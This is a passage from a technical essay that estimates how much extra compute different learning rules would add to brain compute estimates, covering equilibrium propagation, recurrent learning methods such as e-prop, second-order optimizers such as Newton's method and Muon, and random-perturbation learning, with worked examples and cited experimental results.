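An error here means that the right category was not among the network's top five guesses. By this arithmetic, the two versions should take about 7 and 14 times as long as backpropagation, and they took 6.7 and 12 times as long. The agreement is partly luck, because running time also depends on the software, which Kerjan and colleagues say they could speed up. But the agreement suggests that the settling steps account for most of the difference.

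Before this experiment, researchers had tested equilibrium propagation only on much smaller images. The result also beats the 15.3% error rate of AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. So equilibrium propagation can now do what backpropagation could do in about 2012, using roughly ten times the compute. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* finds the same gap across the field, with the largest systems still learning by backpropagation or methods closely derived from it.

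### Learning over time

In the experiments above, each example is a single snapshot. A brain also has to learn that something it did a minute ago caused what is happening now, and the amount of compute this takes depends heavily on the method.

If n neurons all connect to one another, they have n² weights, and one step of the static network takes about n² multiplications. The usual way to train such a network is backpropagation through time, which treats each time step as another layer. It runs the network forward, stores the activity at every step, and then works backwards from the end. The number of multiplications per step still grows as n², and the overhead is again about 3×, but the memory needed grows with the length of the experience. Millidge (2025), in *Generalizing E-prop to Deep Networks*, calls it "entirely unrealistic" for a brain to store its whole history and replay it backwards.

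Learning also takes more compute if the network has to keep learning as it runs. Marschall, Cho and Savin (2019) point out in *A Unified Framework of Online Learning Algorithms for Training Recurrent Neural Networks* that recomputing errors over a window at every step multiplies the work by the length of the window. A 100-step window would therefore take about 100 times as much compute.

Real-time recurrent learning avoids the replay. It tracks how much each weight has influenced each neuron as the network runs, so it can compute the gradient as soon as an error appears. A network with n neurons and n² weights has to store n³ of these influences. At every step, each influence can spread to all n neurons, so updating them takes about n⁴ multiplications per step.

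For n = 1,000, the numbers are:

| Method | Multiplications per step | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Static network | 1 million | 1 million weights |
| Backpropagation through time | a few million | the weights, plus 1,000 for each past step |
| Exact real-time recurrent learning | 1 trillion | 1 billion |
| Local approximations | a few million | a few million |

The exact online method takes about a million times as much compute as the static network, or one static step for every weight. Nudging each weight separately and rerunning the network would take about the same amount.

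The brain's connections are sparse, so it helps to count by synapse instead. *A Taxonomy of Recurrent Learning Rules* (2022) reports that the work per step grows as p² for p synapses, compared with p for the alternatives. With 1e14 synapses, that would be around 1e14 times as much work, which we can safely rule out for the brain as a whole. Marschall and colleagues note that there is also no known biological mechanism for storing a separate number for every pairing of a synapse with a neuron.

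Exact online learning takes little compute in some special networks. If each unit feeds back only onto itself, a weight's influence stays within one unit. *Exploring the Promise and Limits of Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2023) puts the compute for single-layer networks of this kind at about n² per step. *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another such unit, for which the compute for learning scales in the same way as the forward pass. But neurons in the brain connect to one another in loops, so these results don't help much with the brain estimate.

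E-prop, short for eligibility propagation, is a more promising approach. It ignores the indirect influence a weight has through its neuron's effects on other neurons. Each synapse then needs only one running number, called an eligibility trace, which records how much the synapse has recently contributed to its own neuron's activity. When an error signal reaches the neuron, each synapse multiplies the signal by its trace to get a weight change.

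For the simplest spiking neuron, I count about five learning operations per weight at each step: one to compute the latest contribution, two to fade the old trace and add the new contribution, and two to multiply the trace by the error signal and add the result to the weight. The static network needs two operations per weight, so learning raises the total to about seven, or 3.5 times as many.

The approximation may not impair learning much. Marschall and colleagues tested a range of online methods on two artificial tasks and found that how closely a method matched the exact gradient did not by itself explain how well it learned. It is less certain that e-prop, which was developed for a single layer of recurrent neurons, works at scale. Millidge's 2025 note extends the mathematics to deep networks, with compute that grows only in proportion to depth, but it contains no experiments. He adds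 that each set of weights would need its own traces at every layer above it, which would quickly become unmanageable.

Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues have shown that e-prop can run in large networks. Their version updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, which saves a lot of computation because spikes are rare. At 3 spikes per second, a simulation with 0.1-millisecond steps takes more than 3,000 steps between spikes. They ran it with up to 2 million neurons, and it took longer than the same simulation with fixed synapses. However, the 2-million-neuron simulation was a test of speed, and the hardest task their networks learned was recognising handwritten digits.

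### When the static budget already includes the errors

The large multipliers for settling are relative to a network that makes a single forward pass without learning. Carlsmith's baseline instead comes from the number of spikes that arrive at synapses in a real brain, which learns while it fires. If errors travel as ordinary spikes, the baseline already includes those spikes.

The separate item for learning in Carlsmith's sum then only has to cover the remaining work, which is mainly changing the synapses.

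This can reverse the ranking of the methods. In the table below, one unit is the compute for a forward pass. The last column assumes that the static budget covers all the signalling, including errors and settling.

| Method | Signalling | Changing weights | Overhead on a forward pass | Overhead on the brain's spike budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation or feedback alignment | 2 | 1 | 3× | 1.5× |
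| Predictive coding, 10 steps | 21 | 1 | 22× | 1.05× |
| Predictive coding, 50 steps | 101 | 1 | 102× | 1.01× |
| Equilibrium propagation, two nudged phases of 10 steps | 41 | 2 | 43× | 1.05× |

The methods that seemed to need the most compute now add the least to the estimate, because almost all their computation is signalling. If the brain learned by predictive coding with 50 settling steps, Carlsmith's static budget would already include the spikes involved, so multiplying it by 102 would count them about a hundred times.

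The brain's low firing rates support this. If the brain settled once a second in 50 steps, and every synapse carried a spike at each step, each synapse would carry 50 spikes per second. Carlsmith estimates that each carries between 0.1 and 1. So if the brain does settle, it must use far fewer messages than a computer simulation does. A physical system can also settle without calculating each step. For example, *Learning at the Speed of Physics* (2025) describes equilibrium propagation on a machine made of coupled oscillators, which drift into a stable state by themselves.

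This reduction doesn't apply in every case. Some people estimate the brain's compute from artificial networks that do a similar task, such as recognising objects. These networks make only a forward pass, so the full multiplier applies. The spike count also leaves out anything that happens inside a synapse or dendrite. Updating e-prop's eligibility traces, which are local, therefore adds compute, as does calculating the voltages in dendritic models. The reduction is almost zero for exact real-time recurrent learning, because nearly all its compute goes into tracking influences that never travel as spikes.

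If much of the brain's signalling is for learning, the static budget is also too high for a network that has finished learning. With 10 steps of predictive coding, only 1 of the 21 units of signalling is the forward pass. A spike budget of 1e15 FLOP/s would then include about 5e13 FLOP/s for using what the brain already knows. Marblestone similarly suggested to Carlsmith that many of the brain's neurons and synapses might exist to help it find a solution while learning, and that a much smaller computation might be enough afterwards.

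## Would second-order learning need far more compute?

Exact second-order learning would need far more compute. For a network with as many connections as the brain, each learning step would take more than 1e26 times as much compute as a step of gradient descent. Approximations need far less, and some developers already use them to train large language models with a few percent more compute than gradient descent. However, that low figure depends on averaging over very large batches, while a brain learns from one experience at a time.

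### Newton's method

Suppose a network has two weights, *a* and *b*, and its error is 9*a*² + *b*², which is lowest when both weights are zero. If both start at 1, the slope is 18 for *a* and 2 for *b*. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent subtracts 1.8 from *a* and 0.2 from *b*, which takes them to −0.8 and 0.8. The next step takes both to 0.64. *a* overshoots zero at every step while *b* approaches it slowly, and the error takes 11 steps to fall below 1% of its starting value. With a learning rate above about 0.11, *a* would end up further from zero after every step, and a lower learning rate would slow *b* down even more.

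Newton's method avoids the zigzag by dividing each slope by its curvature, which is how much the slope changes per unit of the weight. The slope for a is 18a, so its curvature is 18. For b the curvature is 2. Dividing the slopes of 18 and 2 by these curvatures gives a step of 1 for each weight, so both reach zero in a single update.

Newton's method takes more than one step in a real network, because the error is not a perfect bowl. The weights also interact, so changing b alters the slope for a. The method therefore needs a curvature for every pair of weights, which makes P² entries for P weights. It then has to solve P equations together, which takes about P³/3 operations. *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven, 2025) gives the same scaling and calls the method impractical for large networks. The paper adds that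 a Newton step can increase the error where the error curves downwards, as it often does in a neural network.

| Weights | Curvature entries | FLOPs to solve for one Newton step | FLOPs for one gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 3e8 | 6,000 |
| 1 million | 1e12 | 3e17 | 6 million |
| 1e14 (low estimate of the brain's synapses) | 1e28 | 3e41 | 6e14 |

In the last row, each synapse would have to store 1e14 numbers, one for every synapse in the brain.

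Carlsmith uses "large" and "polynomial" in this sense in the table of learning models he made for Open Philanthropy. The word "polynomial" is a little misleading, since compute proportional to P is polynomial too. The important difference is the power of P, which is 1 for gradient descent and 3 for the exact Newton step. Faster methods of solving the equations can lower the 3 somewhat, but not below 2 if the computer has to read all P² entries.

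Richards told Open Philanthropy in 2019 that people avoided second-order methods because they required too much compute, even though the methods were arguably much better. Compute is still an obstacle to using the exact method, but not for all second-order methods.

### Using curvature without storing it

A computer can use the curvature table without writing it out. In the example above, raising a by 0.01 changes its slope from 18 to 18.18. That change of 0.18 is the curvature multiplied by the nudge. In a network with a billion weights, the computer can likewise nudge all the weights at once in some direction, compute the gradient again, and subtract the old gradient. The difference is approximately the entire table multiplied by the nudge, and finding it takes only one more gradient computation.

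Pearlmutter published an exact version of this calculation in 1994. It avoids the rounding errors that come from subtracting two nearly equal gradients, and it still takes a small multiple of the compute needed for the gradient, regardless of the number of weights.

Finding the Newton step takes more than one such product. The computer has to try a series of directions, using each result to choose the next. If each product takes about as much work as a gradient, 100 of them bring the learning overhead to about 300×, which is large but far below 1e26. Unless the computer measures the curvature on only some of the examples, a larger batch doesn't reduce this overhead much, because each product requires another pass through the whole batch.

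### Approximating one layer at a time

Another option is to store much smaller tables that summarise the curvature within each layer and ignore interactions between layers. K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) keeps one table of how a layer's inputs vary together and another of how its error signals vary together. Shampoo does something similar with the rows and columns of the gradient. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full curvature table would have 1e12 entries, compared with 2 million for the two small tables combined. SOAP, which builds on Shampoo, uses the tables to rotate the gradient onto better axes and then runs Adam along them.

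These methods work well in practice. Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) note in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* that Shampoo won a recent benchmark of training algorithms, beating Adam by 28%.

Muon is simpler still. It keeps a running average of a layer's gradient as a matrix and orthogonalizes it, which means adjusting the matrix so that every direction has about the same strength. If a and b were the only weights with nonzero slopes in a small layer, each connecting a different input to a different output, Muon would turn their slopes of 18 and 2 into two equal steps. Newton's method also took equal steps, but only because both weights started at 1. If b had started at 5, Newton's method would have moved it five times as far as a, while Muon would still have moved them equally.

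Muon doesn't measure curvature, so it is a second-order method only in a loose sense. Researchers often call it one because of its connection to Shampoo. If Shampoo uses only the current gradient, its update is the same as Muon's would be without its running average.

Muon has been used to train large language models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, according to *Turbo-Muon* (Boissin, Massena and colleagues, 2025). Shah, Polloreno and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining*, trained models with up to 4 billion weights and found that Muon needed 10–15% fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) than AdamW, a common version of Adam, to reach the same error. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, compared Muon and SOAP with AdamW on models with up to 72 billion weights. Both reached lower errors than AdamW and kept working with batches of up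 to 100 million tokens, where AdamW did worse.

### What better curvature saved

To measure how much these approximations lose, Abreu and colleagues tried to get close to exact second-order learning. They used the Gauss–Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the error measure but leaves out the curvature of the network itself. Its curvature is therefore never negative, so it does not send the weights toward higher error as Newton's method can.

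Their larger model had 150 million weights, and its matrix would have had more than 2e16 entries. Instead of building it, they replaced the network with a linear approximation around its current weights. They used Muon to find the weights that minimised the approximate error, then moved the real weights towards the answer. Here is how many moves each method took to reach the same error:

| Method | Steps | Tokens per step | Total tokens |
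|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton | 54 | 240 million | 13 billion |
| Gauss–Newton within each layer only | 78 | 120 million | 9 billion |
| SOAP | 292 | 240 million | 70 billion |
| Muon | about 860 | 40 million | 35 billion |

The totals are less reliable than the step counts, because Abreu and colleagues chose batches so large that larger ones would hardly reduce the number of steps. The layer-by-layer result is useful for thinking about the brain. Ignoring all interactions between layers raised the number of steps by only a factor of 1.4, so most of the benefit seems to come from curvature inside each layer.

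The count of 54 steps also understates the work involved. Each Gauss–Newton step contained roughly 1,800 smaller steps, because Muon processed about 131,000 tokens at a time while solving the approximate problem. That makes about 100,000 smaller steps in total.

In Abreu and colleagues' efficient implementation, each of these smaller steps takes one more forward pass than ordinary backpropagation. That implies about 4× the compute of a static network instead of 3×, which is close to their estimate of a roughly 1.5-times slowdown. Their experiments seem to have been slower, though. On the same type of chip, their smaller models trained in two to three hours with standard optimizers and in one to two days with Gauss–Newton.

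The savings also depended on the batch size. When every method had the same 3 billion tokens to learn from, Gauss–Newton did about as well as SOAP with batches of up to 4 million tokens, and did better only with larger ones. With batches of 120 million tokens, Gauss–Newton reached an error of 3.45 while AdamW stayed above 4.4. But AdamW reached 3.4 with batches of 1.2 million. So a learner that can change its weights often may gain little from better estimates of curvature.

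### Why the cheap versions need large batches

Muon orthogonalizes a matrix by repeatedly multiplying it with itself, usually for five rounds of three matrix multiplications each. For a layer with n inputs and n outputs, each multiplication takes 2n³ FLOPs, so the five rounds take 30n³ FLOPs. Muon does this once per batch, whatever the batch size.

A forward pass takes 2n² FLOPs per example. With B examples in a batch, Muon therefore adds 15n/B to the 3× overhead of backpropagation. (In a language model, each token counts as an example.) Shah and colleagues report the same scaling, with an extra cost that grows with the width of the layer and shrinks with the batch. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the formula gives:

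| Examples per batch | Learning overhead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15,003× |
| 100 | 153× |
| 10,000 | 4.5× |
| 1,000,000 | 3.015× |

Measured running times show roughly the same pattern. *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (2026) compares a version of Muon with plain gradient descent on a small image network. Muon made each step 2.92% slower, and the slowdown fell to 0.77% when the work per step grew eightfold. The formula predicts an eightfold fall instead of this fourfold one, but the timings were noisy enough to explain much of the gap. In *Spectral Allocation* (2026), orthogonalization took 8.8% of each training step for a language model with a billion weights and 1,024 sequences per batch.

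Better software can reduce these times. Boissin and colleagues prepare the matrix so that four rounds are enough instead of five. This and faster code cut the time to orthogonalize one matrix from 130 to 46 milliseconds. But a speedup of about three times makes little difference to an overhead of 15,000×.

Orthogonalizing the gradient from a single example would also be pointless. That gradient is the outer product of the layer's inputs and its error signals, so it has only one direction and nothing to even out. Muon can even out several directions only because it averages gradients over many examples, in one batch or over time.

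A learner could avoid most of this work by updating its curvature estimate less often. If it did the full calculation once every 10,000 examples, the overhead for the layer described above would fall from 15,000× to 1.5×. Engineers have had mixed results with this. The standard version of SOAP refreshes its axes about every 10 steps, and Khona and colleagues found that this caused sudden jumps in error when they trained with large batches. In a model with 8 billion weights, training failed. Refreshing the axes at every step, using the current gradient, fixed the problem. A learner that takes one example at a time would probably have less trouble, because its weights would change less between examples.

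K-FAC can also avoid inverting its small tables from scratch, which normally takes about n³ operations each. A single example changes each table in such a simple way that the Sherman–Morrison formula can update the inverse directly for about 4n² FLOPs. Doing this for both tables adds the equivalent of four forward passes, for a total overhead of about 7×. So even with a batch of one, a fully connected layer could use approximate curvature without needing thousands of times the compute.

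The brain's wiring makes this harder. In a fully connected layer, all the neurons have the same inputs, so they can share one table. In the brain, each neuron has its own set of 1,000 to 10,000 inputs. If each neuron needed a separate table, each table would have 1 million to 100 million entries. Updating the inverse after every experience would then take 2,000 to 20,000 times as much compute as a forward pass, even with the Sherman–Morrison formula.

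### Could the brain do it?

In Open Philanthropy's notes, Christiano calls second-order learning in the brain extremely implausible but gives no detailed argument. Marblestone's remark that he had seen no proposal for it is even weaker evidence.

However, other parts of Open Philanthropy's conversations with Marblestone help explain why the exact method fits the brain so poorly. He thought that even thousands of FLOPs per spike through a synapse would be "very strange", because a synapse has a limited number of mechanisms that could do the computing, and all of them are noisy. He and Carlsmith also discussed the tree-like shape of dendrites. Activity on one branch has little fast influence on a distant branch, so a neuron probably doesn't compare every synapse with every other, as a curvature table requires. Muon has a similar problem, since the change to each weight depends on the gradients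 of all the other weights in the layer. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) points out that even on computer chips, moving all this information can cancel the benefit.

These objections are strong if the brain computes curvature explicitly, but much weaker if it gets some of the benefit indirectly. Researchers have proposed several ways it might do so.

**Natural-gradient plasticity.** The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the network's behaviour rather than its weights. This matters for real neurons because a synapse far out on a dendrite has to be stronger than one near the cell body to have the same effect. Ordinary gradient descent gives different results depending on where you measure a synapse's strength. In 2022, Elena Kreutzer, Walter Senn and Mihai Petrovici worked out a natural-gradient rule for a spiking neuron that avoids this problem.

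Computing a natural gradient generally takes about P³ operations, the same as Newton's method. But if a neuron's inputs are roughly independent, most entries in the table are close to zero and the calculation is much simpler. Each synapse then needs a measure of how active its own input is, plus a few numbers shared across the whole neuron. If this took 10 extra FLOPs per synapse, the overhead would rise from 3× to 8×. The rule describes how one neuron adjusts its synapses, so a separate mechanism would have to deliver the error signals.

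In **target propagation**, each layer receives a target, the activity it should have had, instead of an error. The feedback connections learn to run the forward connections in reverse. Suppose a connection has a weight of 10 and its output should be 1 higher. Backpropagation would multiply this error by 10 to get the signal for the layer below, while target propagation divides it by 10, because raising the input by 0.1 is enough. In 2020, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues showed that this kind of division makes target propagation approximate the Gauss–Newton method under certain conditions.

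The compute is modest, at about six times that of a forward pass. The forward pass itself, the pass that sends targets down and the changes to the forward weights together take about three forward passes' worth of work. Training the feedback connections takes about three more, because it involves sending activity up and back down, comparing what returns with what was sent, and correcting the feedback weights.

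**Decorrelation.** García Fernández and colleagues describe a version of backpropagation in which each layer also learns to remove the correlations between its inputs. This brings the ordinary gradient closer to the natural gradient and leaves much less for one of K-FAC's tables to correct. A brain might do something like this with connections between neurons in the same layer. In a fully connected layer, applying and updating these extra connections would roughly double the 3× overhead of backpropagation.

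So Marblestone's remark shouldn't count for much today. Still, these are mathematical models, and none of them shows that real synapses respond to curvature. They also don't support a large multiplier for the brain. They avoid the full table, which is why they might suit a brain and why their overheads are only around 6× to 8×. If the feedback travels as ordinary spikes, Carlsmith's static budget already includes part of that overhead.

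It is also unclear how much a brain would gain from using curvature. Abreu and colleagues saw the biggest improvements with batches of many millions of tokens, where random differences between examples mostly average out. An animal that learns from each experience as it happens has a much noisier gradient, and knowing the curvature does not remove that noise.

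## Is learning by random perturbation cheaper?

Learning by random perturbation can take less compute per second than backpropagation, but it usually takes far more in total. Each trial gives the learner only one number, which reflects all the random changes at once. A brain adjusting 1e14 synapses this way could not work out which changes had helped in a lifetime, unless something narrowed the search.

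### How the two rules work

Take again the connection with a weight of 2, an input of 3 and a right answer of 10. Weight perturbation improves it in three steps:

1. Run the network and record the squared error, 16.
2. Add a small random number to the weight, say 0.01, and run the network again. The error falls to 15.76.
3. Divide the change in error by the noise. The result, −24, is an estimate of the slope, so the weight should go up.

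In a larger network, each weight gets its own random number, and all the weights share the same change in error. *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks* (Werfel, Xie and Seung, 2003) gives the change in each weight as −η(E′ − E)ψ/σ², where E and E′ are the errors without and with noise, ψ is the noise on that weight, σ² is the variance of the noise, and η is the learning rate.

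Node perturbation adds noise to each neuron's summed input instead. If the error falls, that input should shift in the direction of the noise, so each incoming weight changes by −η(E′ − E)ξx/σ², where ξ is the neuron's noise and x is the input through that weight. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs 1,000 random numbers instead of a million.

The table below gives the FLOPs per weight for each pass through a fully connected layer, excluding random number generation. A static network takes 2 FLOPs per weight.

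| Method | Running the network | Adding noise | Changing weights | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3× |
| Node perturbation, clean and noisy pass | 4 | about 0 | 2 | 3× |
| Weight perturbation, clean and noisy pass | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3.5× |
| Node perturbation, noisy pass only | 2 | about 0 | 2 | 2× |
| Weight perturbation, noisy pass only | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.5× |
| Weight perturbation, noisy passes only, one change per 100 passes | 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.015× |

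Perturbation with two passes therefore takes no less compute than backpropagation. *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (Dalm, van Gerven and Ahmad, 2026) likewise puts the FLOPs for its version of node perturbation at about the same as backpropagation. In a shallow network, node perturbation can take slightly more, because backpropagation skips the error signals for the first layer and node perturbation has no such shortcut. Generating random numbers also takes compute on a computer, though a brain already has plenty of noise. If each number took 10 FLOPs to generate, two-pass weight perturbation would have an overhead of 8.5×.

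Carlsmith's table gives node perturbation an overhead of less than 2×. By this count, that requires a single noisy pass and infrequent weight changes. Weight perturbation can easily meet both conditions, because it can hold the same noise for a whole trial and change the weights once at the end. Node perturbation normally draws new noise at every moment, so each synapse has to multiply the noise by its input and add the product to a running total. This keeps the overhead at about 2× however long the trial lasts. The overhead falls below 2× only if noise is added rarely. For example, it would be 1.1× with noise in one pass out of ten.

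Without a clean pass, the learner needs something else to compare the result with. In *Dynamical learning of dynamics* (2019), weight perturbation compares the reward with the reward the learner expected without noise, which could be an average of recent rewards. The learner could also track how the reward changes over time. *Scaling Forward Gradient with Local Losses* (Ren, Kornblith and colleagues, 2022) points out that a physical system does not need a second pass, because its signals already vary over time. In the paper's version, a synapse changes in proportion to its input, the rate of change of its neuron's activity and the rate of change of the reward.

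Computers can also use forward gradients, which Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues proposed in 2022. The program tracks a rate of change alongside every value. It can then calculate exactly how fast the error changes in a random direction without subtracting two nearly equal errors, but each pass still gives the rate for only one direction.

### The price in trials

Suppose a network has two weights, with slopes of 3 and 1, and the noise raises or lowers each weight by one small unit. If both go up, the error rises by 4 units, and the rule estimates both slopes as 4. If the first goes up and the second goes down, the error rises by 2, and the rule estimates the slopes as 2 and −2. Each pair of estimates is wrong, but the two pairs average to the true slopes, 3 and 1.

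With d weights, the estimate for any one weight is its true slope plus the slopes of all the others, each with a random sign. These extra terms average to zero, but in a single trial their variance is the sum of the other weights' squared slopes. Summing over all the weights counts each squared slope d − 1 times, so the squared error of the whole estimate is d − 1 times the squared length of the true gradient. Averaging K independent trials divides this by K, which makes the relative squared error about d/K.

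*An Educated Guess* (Hübotter, Thill and colleagues, 2026) derives nearly the same result for other kinds of noise. For node perturbation, d is the number of neurons instead of weights.

If a person gets one trial per second for 30 years, or about 1e9 trials, the formula gives:

| What the noise changes | d | Relative squared error after 1e9 trials | Time until the error is only as large as the gradient |
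|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1e11 | 100 | 3,200 years |
| Synapses | 1e14 | 100,000 | 3.2 million years |

After 30 years of perturbing neurons, the estimate would point about 84 degrees away from the true gradient, where 90 degrees means no relation. Perturbing synapses instead would give an angle of 89.8 degrees. Running ten trials a second would cut the times in the last column tenfold, which does not help much. Those times are also for estimating just one gradient, for one set of weights.

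Leaving out the clean pass increases the number of trials needed. If errors vary ten times as much between examples as they do because of the noise, the learner needs about 100 times as many trials, because it can't easily tell a helpful change from an easy example. So the versions with the lowest overhead tend to need the most trials.

However, a learner can take a small step after every trial, without first estimating the gradient accurately, and let the errors average out over many steps. Werfel and colleagues calculated how fast this method can learn in a linear network with N inputs and M outputs. The learning rate limits the speed, because steps that are too large amplify the noise until the error grows. At the best learning rate, node perturbation is slower than gradient descent by a factor of M, and weight perturbation by a factor of MN. Each factor equals the number of quantities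 perturbed, so updating after every trial does not remove the dependence on d.

Their simulations used 20 inputs and 25 outputs. For a network of that size, their formulas imply roughly the following numbers of examples to remove 99% of the removable error:

| Method | Examples | Overhead | Total compute, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 92 | 2× | 180 |
| Node perturbation, two passes | 2,300 | 3× | 6,900 |
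| Weight perturbation, two passes | 46,000 | 3.5× | 160,000 |

When Werfel and colleagues set the learning rate low enough for all three methods to work, the methods learned at the same speed, but only because gradient descent was learning far more slowly than it could. They describe their analysis as a worst case of sorts, since every direction in their task matters equally. Perturbation does better if only a few directions matter.

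### Does the number of weights matter?

The size of the network may matter much less than d/K suggests. Oripov, Dienstfrey and colleagues (2025) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested this in *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms* by training nine-layer networks of different widths to recognise photographs of clothing. The largest network had more than 1,000 times as many weights as the smallest.

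The time to estimate the gradient accurately grew as expected, in proportion to the number of weights for weight perturbation and to the square root of that number for node perturbation. But when the networks changed their weights after every perturbation, without averaging, the time to reach 80% accuracy varied less than tenfold across the whole range, and often fell as networks grew. In a network with a million weights, node perturbation reached 80% only about twice as fast as weight perturbation, partly because convolutional layers can have more neurons than weights.

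Oripov and colleagues suggest as an explanation that the inner layers of a very wide network may hardly need training, because random layers already give the last layer enough useful features. If so, most of the weights don't need to learn anything specific, and d overstates the size of the problem. The researchers also varied the number of kinds of clothing, which strongly affected the training time.

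This is good evidence against using d/K as a direct estimate of learning time. It is weaker evidence that perturbation could train a brain, because 80% is an easy target on this task. Backpropagation and both perturbation methods eventually reached 91.6% on one of the networks, and backpropagation was the fastest in simulation.

On harder tasks, perturbation has done much worse. Ren and colleagues trained a 17-million-weight network on ImageNet. With a single overall error score, node perturbation got 98.8% of the test pictures wrong and weight perturbation 97.7%, compared with 36.8% for backpropagation. Random guessing among the 1,000 categories would get 99.9% wrong.

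Depth is also a problem for node perturbation. Naoki Hiratani and colleagues found in 2022 that it needs 100 to 1,000 times as many training cycles as backpropagation, depending on the network's depth and width. Dalm and colleagues report that Hiratani's group also found training was often unstable, in many cases because the weights grew without limit.

Averaging more noise samples before each update can help, but it uses up the compute that perturbation was meant to save. Dalm and colleagues trained a six-layer network on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories. They used a version of node perturbation that measures how much the noise changed each neuron's activity and removes correlations between each layer's inputs. The overheads below exclude the compute for removing correlations, which would make them higher.

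| Method | Overhead | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | about 3× | 14.5% |
| 1 noise sample per update | about 3× | 2.1% |
| 10 noise samples | about 12× | 9.0% |
| 30 noise samples | about 32× | 11.3% |
| 100 noise samples | about 102× | 12.0% |

Another variant, which perturbs one layer at a time, reached 13.4% with 100 samples, but that takes 600 noisy passes per update in a six-layer network. Removing correlations also takes a lot of compute. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, Dalm and colleagues count 14 billion FLOPs for a batch of 1,000 examples, versus 6 billion for ordinary backpropagation. With a single noise sample, that is an overhead of 7× relative to a forward pass.

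The length of a trial affects which kind of perturbation works better. *Gradient-Free Training of Recurrent Neural Networks using Random Perturbations* (2024) notes that typical versions of these methods evaluate an entire sequence by one number, the difference in total error. If 1,000 neurons get new noise at each of 1,000 time steps, that number reflects the combined effect of a million random changes, as many as there are weights in a fully connected network of 1,000 neurons. Weight perturbation keeps the same noise throughout the trial, so its d does not grow with the trial's length.

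The structure of the task can also help weight perturbation. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs but their activity varies in only 10 independent ways, weight noise in the other 990 directions has no effect on its output. In 2023, Züge and colleagues showed that weight perturbation can match or beat node perturbation because of trial length and task dimension. Perturbing neurons therefore looks less attractive for the brain than it does in the lifetime table. Giving each neuron new noise every 10 milliseconds would raise d from 1e11 to 1e13 in a one-second trial.

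### Better guesses

Most recent work tries to shrink d by choosing the noise more carefully. Wang, Markou and Campbell (2025), in *Towards Scalable Backpropagation-Free Gradient Estimation*, use the next layer's weights to predict which directions the gradient could lie in, and then guess only within the 10 most important ones. They trained networks with three hidden layers on MNIST-1D, a small test with 10 classes of digit-like signals. Training accuracy after 300 passes through the data was:

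| Method | 64 neurons per layer | 512 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Weight perturbation | 12.1% | 17.7% |
| Node perturbation | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Guesses in 10 directions | 26.8% | 58.1% |
| Backpropagation | 53.6% | 100% |

Every method did better in the wider network, which fits the results of Oripov and colleagues. But backpropagation improved so much more that its lead over weight and node perturbation roughly doubled. The narrowed guesses did much better than either, though they took extra compute. Training the wider network this way took 40 hours on a laptop, or 6 hours with a faster approximation, while a simpler method of narrowing the guesses took 26 minutes and reached about 49%. Wang and colleagues had not optimised their code, so the true difference in time may be smaller.

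Their method is also less suitable for a brain than plain perturbation, because it multiplies the noise by the next layer's weights in reverse. That brings back the problem of mirrored weights, which plain perturbation avoids.

Hübotter and colleagues use only information from the layer itself. They add more noise to weights in directions where the layer's inputs are most active, since changes there have the largest effect on its output. On clothing photographs and small colour photographs, this beat ordinary weight perturbation by 3.5 to 15 percentage points. However, they perturbed one layer at a time. Their method also got a separate error for each of the 128 examples in a training batch, whereas a person usually gets one result per attempt.

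Brains may narrow the noise in a similar way. The activity of a large group of neurons tends to stay within a small number of patterns, called the neural manifold. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (Kang, Richards and Sabatini, 2026) restricts the noise to these patterns. It shows that the gradient tends to lie within them too, because training has adapted the later layers to that kind of activity. In the paper's tests, the number of patterns grew slowly as the network got wider.

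They derive a formula for the squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient after K trials. With ordinary noise, it is about K/(K + n + 1) for n neurons. With restricted noise, it is about αK/(K + p + 1), where p is the number of patterns and α is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies within their span. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons, 100 patterns and an α of 0.8. After 100 trials, the squared cosine is about 0.01 with ordinary noise, an angle of 84 degrees, and about 0.40 with restricted noise, an angle of 51 degrees. Restricted noise can never raise it above 0.8, but ordinary noise would need about 40,000 trials to reach that value.

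Restricted noise worked clearly better than ordinary noise on small colour photographs, on ImageNet and in a recurrent network with a memory task. It performed nearly as well as backpropagation on the small photographs but not on ImageNet. In the two image tests, Kang and colleagues used the noise to learn feedback connections, which then carried detailed errors to the neurons, rather than training the network from a single reward. The compute per step is therefore closer to that of backpropagation than to that of simple perturbation. Only the recurrent network learned directly from perturbed weights.

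If part of a task has a known solution, a learner can leave that part out of the search. *Scalable Perturbation Learning for Online Self-Supervised Learning in Echo State Networks* (Yamada and Fujiwara, 2026) does this for a network with fixed, random recurrent connections, by perturbing only the part of the solution that depends on the inputs. With 1,000 recurrent neurons and 3 inputs, this would reduce d to 3, from 1,000 for node perturbation or a million for weight perturbation.

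Evolution strategies instead use more trials. They make many randomly altered copies of a network, test each one, and move the original weights towards those of the copies that did best. This is essentially weight perturbation with many noise samples per update.

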